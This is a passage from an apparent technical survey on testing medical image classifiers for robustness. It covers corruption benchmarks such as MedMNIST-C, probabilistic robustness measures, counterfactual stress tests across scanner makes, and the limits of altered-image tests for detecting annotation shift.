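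so a score at the 90th percentile on the new scanner becomes the 90th-percentile score on the old one. About 250 unlabelled examinations were enough. For one unfamiliar mammography scanner, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 rose from 0.295 to 0.651. The method also quickly restored the balance of errors after a simulated software update made every image sharper. But it keeps the share of flagged patients constant, which is wrong if the new hospital has more disease.

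### MedMNIST-C

Pohjonen and colleagues' alterations suit tissue slides, but other kinds of image have different faults. In *MedMNIST-C*, Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2024) therefore built a public benchmark of altered test images from 12 small medical collections, covering nine kinds of imaging. Tissue slides get air bubbles and stain deposits, X-rays get electronic noise, and skin photographs get the black corners and printed characters that a camera can add. Each alteration has five levels of severity.

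Some alterations are harder than others, so the benchmark compares each network with AlexNet, an early image classifier. Let $E_s$ be a network's error at severity $s$, averaged over the classes, and $E_0$ its error on unaltered images. For each alteration, the relative error is

$$\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}(E_s-E_0)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}(E_s^{\text{AlexNet}}-E_0^{\text{AlexNet}})}.$$

A value below 1 means that the network loses less accuracy than AlexNet. The next table gives averages over all 12 collections.

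| Network | Balanced accuracy, unaltered | Balanced accuracy, altered | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 80.5% | 65.9% | 1.14 |
| DenseNet121 | 79.8% | 59.4% | 1.48 |
| Transformer (ViT-B) | 78.9% | 72.0% | 0.60 |
| AlexNet | 78.7% | 62.9% | 1.00 |
| ResNet50 | 75.4% | 56.2% | 1.66 |

The network that was most accurate on unaltered images was not the most accurate on altered ones. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* found adversarial training mostly helpful on corrupted images from the same benchmark.

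Di Salvo and colleagues also used their alterations for training, and their results show how much overlap between training and test alterations can inflate a method's measured gain. Average AUC rose by 0.092 when a network trained on the same alterations that appeared in the test, but by 0.040 when the test used only categories of alteration left out of training. The second gain was almost the same as RandAugment's 0.039.

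### Probabilistic robustness

A benchmark with five fixed severities does not show how often a plausible change would cause an error. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a classifier labels an image correctly after a random change. If $x$ is the image, $y$ its true label, $\delta$ the change and $D$ the distribution from which one draws the change, limited to a size $r$, then

$$PR(x,r)=\Pr_{\delta\sim D,\ \|\delta\|\le r}\big[f(x+\delta)=y\big].$$

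In practice, one draws many random changes and counts the correct answers. If 100 draws produce no error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%.

*Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao, July 2026) applied this measure to the tissue patches of PathMNIST. An 18-layer network classified 90.68% of unaltered images correctly. Its probabilistic robustness was 77.03% for changes in colour saturation, 66.03% for poor focus and 40.20% for motion blur. A 50-layer network was more accurate on unaltered images, but its probabilistic robustness for motion blur was hardly better, at 40.74%.

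These percentages cover only the images that the network classifies correctly before the change, so they are not directly comparable with ordinary accuracy. The study follows the protocol in *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Under motion blur, the 18-layer network keeps the right answer for about 0.907 × 0.402, or 36%, of all images.

*PRBench* also compares random changes with worst-case ones on the same networks. The results below are for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 photographs, with noise measured on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Figures in the attack column are based on all test images.

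| Training | Accuracy, unaltered | PR, noise up to 0.03 | PR, noise up to 0.12 | Accuracy, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 0% |
| With random noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 83.83% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 46.34% |

The ordinary network nearly always tolerates weak noise, but an attacker can fool it on every image. It fails a worst-case test because of harmful changes that are too rare to affect its probabilistic robustness.

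The researchers conclude that adversarial training provides probabilistic robustness "for free", but under weak noise (first column) the adversarially trained network keeps the right answer for about 84% of all images, compared with about 93% for the ordinary network. It has a clear advantage only under strong noise, with 80% compared with 45%.

A network with a high average can also be fragile on some images. With weak noise, the ordinary network averaged 97.64%, but for about 10% of the images it had classified correctly, more than one random change in 100 led to an error.

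Probabilistic robustness reflects hospital conditions better than a worst-case test does, provided that $D$ resembles the changes that happen in practice. But it draws a new change for each image, whereas a new scanner changes every patient's image in much the same way. If 3% of brightness settings make a classifier useless and the rest do no harm, its probabilistic robustness is 97%, but a hospital whose scanner has one of the bad settings will get useless results for all its patients.

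### Altered images compared with real changes of scanner

All these tests depend on choosing realistic alterations. Boone, Biparva and colleagues (2022) created *ROOD-MRI*, a benchmark for programs that outline structures in brain scans. They set the severity levels of the alterations from their own experience because few studies had measured how much scans differ between sites.

Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, tested whether simple image alterations predict how a classifier performs on images from a different make of scanner. They trained pneumonia classifiers on Spanish X-rays from one make and tested them on X-rays from another, after matching the patients' ages and the frequency of pneumonia. Performance fell much more on Philips images than changes in brightness, contrast, sharpness or blur had suggested.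 When classifiers trained on Philips images were tested on the other make, performance rose, which none of the simple alterations predicted.

An alternative to simple alterations is a generative model that redraws each X-ray as another scanner might have produced it. The model encodes the image, replaces the recorded scanner type and decodes the result, which should leave the patient's anatomy largely unchanged. Across 18 classifiers, the change in performance on the redrawn images correlated at 0.93 with the real change, compared with 0.30 for the best simple alteration.

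This correlation mostly shows that the method predicted a fall on one scanner and a rise on the other. The rank correlation was only 0.49, whereas a method that predicted both directions correctly but ordered the nine classifiers within each direction at random would average about 0.53. The scanner experiment therefore gives no evidence that redrawn images can identify the more robust of two classifiers. A similar experiment with patients' recorded sex was more encouraging, with a rank correlation of 0.70. The method is also less convenient than simple alterations because the generative model has to train on images from the new scanner, though these need no disease labels.

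The effects of real scanner changes vary widely. In *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024) used seven public collections to train networks on images from one manufacturer's scanners and test them on images from others. The AUC fell by an average of 0.097 for MRI, 0.067 for X-rays and 0.02 for CT. They attribute the small loss for CT to its more standardised machines. That is plausible, but the MRI average depends heavily on one prostate network trained on Siemens scans, whose AUC fell from 0.791 to 0.505. Without it, the average MRI loss is 0.034, less than for X-rays. Adding random noise to the training images did not improve performance on other scanners, so robustness to a simple artificial alteration does not necessarily carry over to a real change of scanner.

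A test at a new hospital includes that hospital's own patients and changes that nobody thought to simulate. It usually cannot show why the classifier failed, and the average result can hide groups of patients on whom the classifier does badly. OODSelect was designed to find such groups. Test results can also go out of date. In the older mammograms that Kelly and colleagues studied, the system recalled 6.3% of women imaged on one Hologic model and 10.9% of those imaged on its successor.

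Tests on altered images cannot detect annotation shift, because every altered image keeps its original label. In the earlier example of hospitals A and B, which use different thresholds, a classifier that follows B's rule perfectly could pass every test on altered images from B and still miss half of the patients whom A's doctors would call diseased. An external test at A would detect this only if A's own doctors supplied the labels. If the developer had B's radiologists label A's images, the results would not show the disagreement.
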